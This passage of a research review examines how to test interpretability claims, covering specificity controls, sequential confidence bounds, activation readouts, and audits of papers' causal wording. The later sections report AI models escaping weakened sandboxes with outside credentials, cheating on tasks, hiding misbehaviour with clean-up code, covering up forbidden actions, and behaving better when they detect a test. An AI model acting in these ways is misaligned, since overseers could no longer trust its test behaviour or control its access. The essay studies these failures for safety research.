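- **Off-target damage** is harm to other behaviour. Raising the feature shouldn't make the model worse at grammar or arithmetic.
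- **Same-budget baselines** are cheap interventions of comparable size, such as adding the activation for the word "great". The feature should do better than these.

The researcher repeats the intervention at several strengths and plots the intended effect against the off-target damage. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* calls this curve a specificity frontier. Suppose that at low strength, intervening on the feature changes 40% of verdicts and lowers accuracy on other tasks by one percentage point, while the baseline changes 30% with the same drop in accuracy. At high strength, both change 80% of verdicts, but accuracy falls by ten points with the feature and only five with the baseline. Reporting only the low-strength result would make the feature look better than it is.

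The paper uses a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, to show that evidence about the intended effect alone can miss failures involving particular words and negation.

The four checks can refute different claims. If a feature responds to "not great" as it does to praise, it doesn't represent approval, though it may represent the word "great". Damage to other tasks counts against the claim that a component serves only one task, but not against the claim that the model uses it for that task. The shared MLP layers could well be necessary for both tasks they affect.

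An analyst can still choose easy negatives, a weak baseline or a narrow set of other tasks. For example, someone who measures only grammar won't notice damage to arithmetic. All four checks also measure the effects of an edit, so they don't establish that the unedited model uses the same pathway. A parasite feature could pass them if its effects were narrow enough.

### Guarantees that survive repeated looking

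Researchers often decide whether to stop an experiment as the results come in, which can make an ordinary margin of error misleading. A 95% confidence interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value if the researcher calculates it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Someone who checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, and stops when the result looks good, has several chances to be wrong.

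*Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides margins that allow for this. The researcher first declares which inputs the claim covers, which interventions it covers and how to score each result from 0 to 1. The claim is then about θ, the average score over all those inputs and interventions. For n random tests and a single look, the margin is

±√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, this is ±0.030.

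To let the researcher check the result after every test, the method replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller values add up to δ over all n, so the chance that *any* interval misses θ is at most 5%, whenever the researcher stops. This widens the margin to ±0.070 at 2,000 tests.

A cleverer version is based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a proposed average, m. After n results, the gambler has

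Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where Y is each score and λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing that score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and there is at most a 5% chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units. The researcher can therefore reject any m against which the gambler does reach 20. When the scores vary little, false values of m fail quickly. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the margin at 2,000 tests was only about ±0.005.

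Researchers who look for failures may test some interventions more often than they declared, so the paper's method gives those results less weight. If an intervention is tested twice as often as declared, each result counts half as much. If researchers try K circuits and report the best, they can use δ/K for each circuit.

These guarantees cover only the claim that the researcher declared. An experiment on handwritten digits simplified a network by keeping the 256 of 512 neurons in one layer whose activations varied most, then compared it with the original under interchange interventions. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on an estimated 99.0% of tests, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, agreement was 68.9%, with a margin of 4.6 points. This refutes a claim of at least 90% agreement at the 50% swap rate,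 but not the claim at the 10% rate.

An experiment refutes a claim only if the whole interval lies below the threshold. If the researcher runs out of tests while the interval still includes the threshold, the claim is neither certified nor refuted.

The GPT-2 results show that a certificate can provide little evidence about which circuit is right. Restoring the three name movers in a corrupted run recovered an estimated 96.4% of the normal behaviour, while restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both qualified for a certificate of at least 90% recovery after little more than 100 prompts. The score is also capped at 1, so an edit with far too large an effect counts as perfect, which hides one warning sign of a manufactured pathway.

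An analyst who dislikes a result can still declare milder interventions and rerun the test, or change the scoring method. Under heavy swapping, one simplified network scored 0.674 when matching answers were counted and 0.578 when the full output probabilities were compared. The guarantee for each number would be valid, but it wouldn't account for the analyst's choice between them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting results for several kinds of intervention. It also acknowledges that a precise estimate can't establish that the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure.

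### Thresholds fixed in advance

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* addresses the problem of moving goalposts by setting four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The study trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, including how deep the nesting was. It then compared the network with a specification, a detailed description of what each part does:

| Comparison | Threshold | Result |
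|---|---|---|
| Difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Squared difference between weights | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of ablating a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The network missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and the paper reports this as a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. To check that the threshold was meaningful, a copy of the network was altered to confuse neighbouring depths. The difference in outputs rose to 0.226, almost a thousand times that of the real network, so the test can detect a gross error.

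The paper acknowledges that the network was bound to pass the other three tests. The specification is the trained network with labels added, so its weights can't differ from the network's. The predicted effects come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up small changes along a path between two activations. By a mathematical identity, the total equals the measured effect of the ablation, apart from a small numerical error. The network could have failed only the test of its outputs, so passing all four would have provided almost no evidence about whether the labels were right.

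The original, more demanding plan called for a specification compiled from a separately written program and predictions from attribution patching, which estimates an effect from a single gradient. Across five trained networks, the correlations between those predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the threshold, so the study switched to integrated gradients. It also replaced the compiled program because the compiler wasn't available, and changed the penalty on large weights during training because the planned one made the output threshold impossible to reach.

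Each change had a sensible reason. Attribution patching, for example, is unreliable in a fully trained network, where gradients are small and noisy. But the thresholds stayed the same while the quantities being compared changed, so predictions that had been failing the test could no longer fail it. To prevent this, researchers would have to set the source of the predictions in advance, as well as the threshold. They would also have to compare the sizes of the predicted and real effects, since the two can correlate perfectly even if every predicted effect is half as large as the real one.

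The study's more demanding tests used the specification of one network to predict four others, trained from different starting points. Three of the four met the output threshold. But even after the best available alignment, the weights differed by at least 0.264, compared with a limit of 0.001, and the correlations for component effects were between 0.52 and 0.69. This refutes the claim that the detailed description carries over from one network to another. After this failure, the paper proposed that the networks store similar information along rotated directions, then tested that explanation on nine Pythia models that it was not based on.

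*What survives control calibration* fixed more of the procedure in advance. Its acceptance rule for causal abstractions covered the search for candidates, the matched controls and the tests on new data. The paper applied the rule in three settings and reports a negative result. In one setting, the procedure could not evaluate many of the more complex candidates, so the result provides little evidence about them.

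## Claims about what released models are thinking

Most of the experiments so far used small or old models. AI developers also make claims about what their newest models are thinking, often in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety when they release it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from system cards by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The first claim is that a model considered its workaround for some permissions legitimate, and the second is that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour.

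Claims about what a released model is thinking usually rest on a readout, which is text that a tool produces from the model's activations. Developers also worry that a model may have behaved well in a safety test only because it recognised the test. Checking this requires a different kind of evidence, because it is a claim about what caused the behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

The labels on SAE features are a simple kind of readout. Newer tools write whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one, the NLA, which uses three copies of the model under study:

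- The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
- The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reproduced activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this process explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. But they found that descriptions became more informative during training, for example by revealing a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the context.

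An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, so a researcher can ask it about a particular stretch of text. The Jacobian lens uses a linear map for each layer, instead of a text generator, to convert an activation into a list of concepts. Each map is an average of Jacobians taken at many positions in many texts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function would change if each input changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. A linear map can't make up a story as a language model can, but the concepts it lists may still have no effect on the model's behaviour.

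NLAs sometimes make things up. According to one readout, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but a readout's description of the model's reasoning can't be checked that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across readouts and tries to confirm them by other methods.

### Could the readout come from the prompt?

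In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something compromising about the engineer. In some runs, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude suspected it was being tested.

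Another possible explanation is that the verbaliser added the remark about a constructed scenario itself. The activation carries details of the prompt, such as the engineer, the secret and the shutdown, and describing them helps the reconstructor. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so it could recover those details and add the remark even if the activation doesn't encode it. Training wouldn't necessarily discourage this, because if the verbaliser always adds the remark when describing prompts of this type, the remark helps the reconstructor identify the type.

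Anthropic found that NLA readouts indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for real conversations whose users had opted in to training. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. These differences show that the verbaliser doesn't mention tests indiscriminately. But test prompts often look different from real conversations, so a language model given only the text might flag many of the same transcripts. Comparing its results with the NLA readouts would show how much the activations add.

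An auditing game does include such a baseline. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor with NLAs discovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without them, so the readouts were useful. However, Karvonen and colleagues argue that such models are unusually easy to read. Narrow training leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt, so the auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In an ordinary model, the cause of an odd response is usually something in the prompt.

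Karvonen and colleagues also examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to explain a puzzling behaviour. In one, Claude replied to English prompts in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models trained before the NLA paper appeared. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The readouts may still be right, but this result suggests that deciding which hypothesis is right is harder than thinking of it.

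### Predicting new cases

We can trust a description somewhat more if it correctly predicts what happens on inputs that weren't used to write it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies this idea to the labels on SAE features. Its system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them, and revises the label. One feature was originally labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

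A revised label scored best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. But revised labels had an advantage in number, with up to four for each original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would still score best 80% of the time. Even a perfect label would only predict when the feature is active, which may not help anyone predict what the model will do.

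CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built, tests this second kind of prediction. Its name stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and it has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Collect 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. **Screen.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and that question stays fixed from then on.
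3. **Investigate.** Have an agent edit the prompt, collect 30 new responses and measure how often the behaviour now occurs. It tries 10 to 15 edits, including some meant to refute rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that included the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two values "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

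Renaming just one value also removed most of the errors, so the mistake depends on having both names. The names "upper" and "lower" produced errors 57% of the time. Showing the function without the surrounding code left the error rate at 93%, which rules out the rest of the program as the cause. These experiments support a claim about which part of the prompt matters, but they don't show which activations are involved.

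### Do interpretability tools help?

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a test for interpretability tools. Each question presents a claim that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between so that chance variation would rarely produce a wrong label. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigating agent chose to try. After they removed claims with vague explanations, results that couldn't be reproduced, or edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

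A second language model, the predictor, read the original transcript and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. They couldn't intervene on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

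| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. It also held for Gemma when Karvonen and colleagues removed the filters or changed the number of tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better instructions and settings, but it found none.

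The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, but more than 80% of the changes in each group were towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The readouts mostly made the predictor more likely to reject claims, whether true or false, so the gain on false claims roughly offset the loss on true ones.

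In one failure, a sensible readout was misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known example. But Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour.

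Readouts usually contained references to both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever a link between them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by only 0.001.

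The readouts may still have been accurate, describing information that the predictor could already see in the transcript. The causal relationship may be missing from the activations and perhaps visible only in the weights or circuits, or current tools may fail to extract it from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Nobody knows the highest possible score either, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them.

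### Asking the model itself

Explanations can also come from a model's own account. In one CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows and, in its written reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's popularity. It chose the show in all 30 responses when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. To test whether these predictions used information about the model's own internals, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama-3.1-8B. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Accurate self-prediction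 is therefore no evidence that a model can inspect its own activations, since another model trained on the same examples does equally well.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. These helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### How far to rely on a readout

Many system-card claims are about what a model believed, which CHIVE doesn't test directly. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that these claims often imply that the model's behavior depended on the belief. For example, a model's belief that its way around some permissions was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions without that belief. They conclude that a readout alone should be treated as only suggestive evidence for a causal claim, and that researchers should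 ideally test the claim by changing the prompt or the activations. They also want developers to separate what a readout adds from what is already clear from the transcript, which most case studies in system cards don't do.

They accept that the tools might do better on the behaviours in system cards, such as writing code to fool a grader, because a model may represent these more distinctly than a mistake about parameter names. That is possible, but no one has shown it yet.

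*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is investing in such tools anyway. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations has become more urgent. A monitor is useful if it flags enough bad transcripts for people to inspect, and researchers can measure this whether or not its readouts identify causes.

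### Behaving well because of a test

Anthropic tested whether recent Claude models would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models did that it suspected it was being tested, so the lower rate may reflect better behavior in general or only better behavior when it suspects a test.

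For a given scenario, let p₁ be the chance that the model misbehaves when it treats the scenario as a test, and p₀ the chance when it doesn't, with everything else the same. The claim that recognising the test causes good behaviour implies that p₀ is greater than p₁. If the model recognises the test in a share q of runs, the rate that researchers observe is

q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

Suppose q is 90% and the observed rate is 1%. If recognition makes no difference, p₀ is also 1%. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, p₀ is 10%. The test result is the same in both cases, yet the second model is ten times as likely to misbehave when it believes the situation is real.

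To find out whether recognising a test reduces a model's misbehaviour, researchers have to change the recognition and keep everything else the same. Comparing runs with and without signs of recognition isn't enough, because recognition might occur mainly in runs with careful reasoning, which might reduce misbehaviour by itself.

Measures of how often models recognise tests are much more common than measures of p₀. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigating model with interpretability tools review audit transcripts, and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the connection is the judge's interpretation of the readouts, and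 the CHIVE results suggest caution about inferring causes that way. cheema argues that the system card gives almost no indication of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, since a model that thinks nothing is real might take more risks.

A model's activations can encode information that has little effect on its behaviour. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Much of that information may go unused, like the idle variable in M*.

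### Adding or removing the recognition

The simplest intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. The line might also work as a warning that someone is watching for cheating, so it would also be useful to test a line saying that an employer monitors the work. The experiment also makes the model more aware that it is being tested, whereas a developer who wants to know p₀ has to remove that awareness.

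OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's models to remove or add remarks about being tested. The Decoder reports that covert rule-breaking became more common when the remarks were removed and less common when they were added. This is evidence that the remarks affect behaviour. But if models can also recognise a test without writing it down, some recognition remains after the remarks are removed, and the true p₀ could be higher than the estimate from the edited runs.

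Anthropic has therefore intervened on activations. In general, researchers first find a direction v that separates situations the model treats as tests from others. With v scaled to length 1, they can remove an activation's component along it,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

or push the activation a fixed distance the other way. They then rerun the test and count how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic included an experiment of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing the representations of being tested increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model.

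Such an increase supports the claim only to the extent that it exceeds the increase from suppressing other directions. Pushing activations in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may refuse fewer harmful requests. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 2% to 8% when researchers suppress v, and from 2% to 6% when they suppress random directions equally strongly. Only 2 of the 6 percentage points would then be specific to v.

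Comparing the edit with random directions doesn't rule out that it works by changing how much the model trusts the user. The direction that separates tests from real use may also carry suspicion of the user, because many safety tests feature users with bad intentions. Suppressing that suspicion could make the model cooperate with misuse more often, even if recognising tests had no effect. A better control would be a direction for distrust of the user, taken from conversations that don't resemble tests. The edit might also act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as some of the earlier interventions did.

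If suppression changes nothing, the claim may still be true. The model could represent the test in several places, so suppressing one direction leaves the other representations active. The model may also have two reasons to behave well, each sufficient on its own. A model that would refuse to blackmail anyone on principle, and would also behave well in any test it noticed, will still refuse when researchers suppress its recognition of the test. In that case p₀ is low, which is what the developer wanted to know.

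### Situations that nobody can stage

Even a perfect suppression experiment measures how a model behaves in a test it doesn't recognise as a test. To draw conclusions about real situations, developers have to assume that the model behaves similarly there. For ordinary work, they can check this by comparing suppressed runs with records of real coding sessions. They can also make tests more realistic, until neither the model's words nor its activations distinguish them from real use.

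Neither check is available for the most serious cases. No developer can give a model a real chance to take over a power grid to see what it does, and records of normal use contain no such opportunity. Real incidents help a little, because investigators can study what drove the model's decisions. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. But investigators can study only the situations that happened to arise, and only after the model has acted. Suppressed tests and smaller incidents can support a claim about what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had, but no experiment available today could refute it directly.

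## Audits of what published papers claim

A sentence in a research paper, like one in a system card, can imply more than the experiment behind it tested. Two groups have tried to measure how often this happens. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods used to support them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims need.

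### Scoring words against methods

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They scored each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for its method and once for its wording. These are some of their rules:

| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, recording which SAE features are active | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
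| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method. The gap is two levels if researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" something, and one level if they patch some activations and write that they have found "the circuit".

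One claim was purely conceptual, so it had no method to score. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two. So 53.5% of the scored claims went beyond their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Twelve of them had a gap only because of the word "the" or a conventional verb, and not counting these as gaps lowers the figure to 47.0%. Claims in abstracts went beyond their evidence about as often as claims in the rest of the papers (53.3% against 52.9%), so the need to be brief doesn't explain the gaps.

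Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims using the same written rules. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, so the wording scores fell short of the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording score to only 34.4% of the claims.

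The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as the coder to 65.6% with Mistral Large, so "about half" is a rough midpoint. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 53.5% of claims in the original session, but in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

Some of the rules also conflict with advice elsewhere in the same paper. The coders scored "encodes" as a level 3 word, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist, a probe is enough to support that sentence, and the two-level gap disappears.

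### Looking for stated assumptions

An identification assumption must be true for the evidence to single out the causal claim. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the proposed circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the score measures the behaviour in question. Makelov and colleagues showed in GPT-2 how patching can activate a dormant pathway.

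Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, which they chose by hand to cover several kinds of interpretability research. A single coder searched the main texts and found no section devoted to identification assumptions in any of them. Six papers discussed such assumptions partially, and four stated none. The coder also looked for what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, where a paper offers a good score, such as a high IIA, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify it. Five papers did this and three did it partially. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

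The second audit covered 30 papers, and its two human coders also found no dedicated section in any of them. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Abstracts rarely mention such a section, so the coders were very unlikely to find one even if it existed. The result from the first ten papers is better evidence, though ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is.

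The count of substitutions was 19 of 30 if Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders with the more lenient label, and 26 if they used the harsher one. Agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. It could equally mean that the coding rules are vague, and it's hard to see what level of agreement Lin and Liu would have counted against their case.

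Lin and Liu's entry for the name circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates the difficulty. The coder recorded no test that could have counted against the circuit claim. But Wang and colleagues ran a completeness check, which their circuit failed for some sets of heads. That check tests the first assumption on Lin and Liu's list, although Wang and colleagues didn't call it an identification assumption.

### What a count of words can tell us

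Joshi and colleagues say their study measures the risk that readers will take a claim to be stronger than its evidence. They warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper had gaps of up to two levels even though several groups had replicated its results. The coders scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". If a paper's abstract called something "the circuit", they gave the paper no credit for acknowledging possible alternatives later.

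A claim with no gap can also be false. Suppose researchers patch a parasite feature and report that it "mediates" the choice between "is" and "are". The method and the wording are both at level 2, so the claim gets a perfect score, but it is false because the patch created the pathway.

The audits support the view that the field's verbs are a poor guide to what a researcher tested. Seven models given the same written rules often disagreed about how strong a claim a sentence makes, and human readers without any rules may well disagree too. To estimate how many published dependence claims are unsupported, someone would have to check the experiments in a random sample of papers, using controls like those in earlier sections.

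### Can anyone verify a counterfactual?

Most of the gaps were between levels 2 and 3, so the result depends on what counts as counterfactual evidence. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one for "The Colosseum is in".

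Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: inferring the unobserved factors behind a particular case from what happened, changing the variable of interest, and working out the consequences with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack the causal model that the other two require.

This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because a doctor can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, and the patient's recovery depends on many things that nobody recorded. With a neural network, the researcher has both the weights and the input, which together fix the output probabilities. There are no unobserved factors to infer, and the network itself is the causal model. If h′ is the layer-5 activation from the Colosseum prompt, and F is the computation of all the later layers, the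 counterfactual output is F(h′). One run computes this output, apart from small rounding differences between runs. If the model picks its words at random from those probabilities, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.

Joshi and colleagues seem to accept part of this. Their coding rules place patching on a single, specified prompt at level 3, and one of the research topics they list is when patching gives a true counterfactual.

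A counterfactual about activations is easy to check once it is fully specified, including what else stays fixed. For example, "What would the output have been without the name movers?" has one correct answer if the backup heads can respond and another if the researcher holds them at their normal values.

Counterfactuals about concepts are harder, because they need an agreed map between the concept and the activations. For example, would the circuit M* have given a different output on 1, 1, 0, 1 if it had judged the first pair differently? The answer is no under the obvious map and yes under the one that turns M* into M. We can rerun M* exactly, but that doesn't show which map to use.

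The claim that a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the harm is of this second kind, and Joshi and colleagues are largely right about such claims. They say that these claims need "controlled supervision", and their discussion of labels suggests that this would include data in which concepts such as honesty and formality vary separately. Even with such data, the choice of map would need justification.

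Some of the disagreement is about what "counterfactual" means. In another version of their abstract, Joshi and colleagues define counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples, which researchers can often check by running the model on those examples. Mueller, a co-author, had earlier used the term for the kind of dependence that ordinary ablations test.

This distinction changes how to read the gaps in the audit. A researcher who has patched activations over many prompts and writes that a layer "encodes" sentiment could easily add some single-prompt counterfactuals. The audit would then place the method at level 3 and no longer record a gap, but the translation from activations to sentiment would be no better supported. Similarly, the evidence missing from a claim about "the circuit" is a comparison with other circuits. Joshi and colleagues write that this kind of mismatch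 is not about levels, although their coding rules treat it as if it were.

### Disclosure and outside audit

Lin and Liu propose a rule modelled on economics, where a researcher who claims that a job-training scheme raised wages is expected to explain why participants are comparable with non-participants. Under this rule, interpretability researchers would state in a paper's abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, why the evidence is supposed to identify the cause. In the main text, they would number their assumptions and give reasons to believe each one. For every core assumption, they would have to provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

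Lin and Liu's best argument for stating assumptions is the history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Early papers assumed, without saying so, that an SAE recovers the model's own units. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. If the early papers had stated it, someone might have tested it sooner.

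But researchers can follow the rule by describing a possible refutation without looking for it. They can also avoid the rule by describing their results in non-causal terms. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could turn into boilerplate. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues is less demanding, but two of its questions seem especially useful: which alternatives the experiment did not rule out, and which models and data the claim covers.

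Lan and colleagues want people outside the original team to do more of the checking. They point out that replications, failed extensions and criticisms often end up in chat servers and social media threads, where most readers of the paper never find them. They propose a public platform that would collect this material and keep every paper open to review indefinitely. The community would turn practices that work into guidelines, as biologists have done for reporting gene-activity experiments. They also propose a system to record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on.

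Such a record could, for example, link the search method that Gong and colleagues tested on the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small to the measurements that cast doubt on three of those heads. A reader of one paper now finds the other only by chance.

The platform would need enough researchers to contribute, and Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They motivate the proposal with a dispute between two teams over how networks combine permutations. Both teams had reported strong test results, which supports the warning.

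### Is success on useful tasks enough?

Some researchers think the attention to causal claims is misplaced. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which track a goal they care about. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, from seeking a full account of models' mechanisms to doing safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

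Nanda and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This result is useful to an auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour, whether or not that direction is the variable the model uses.

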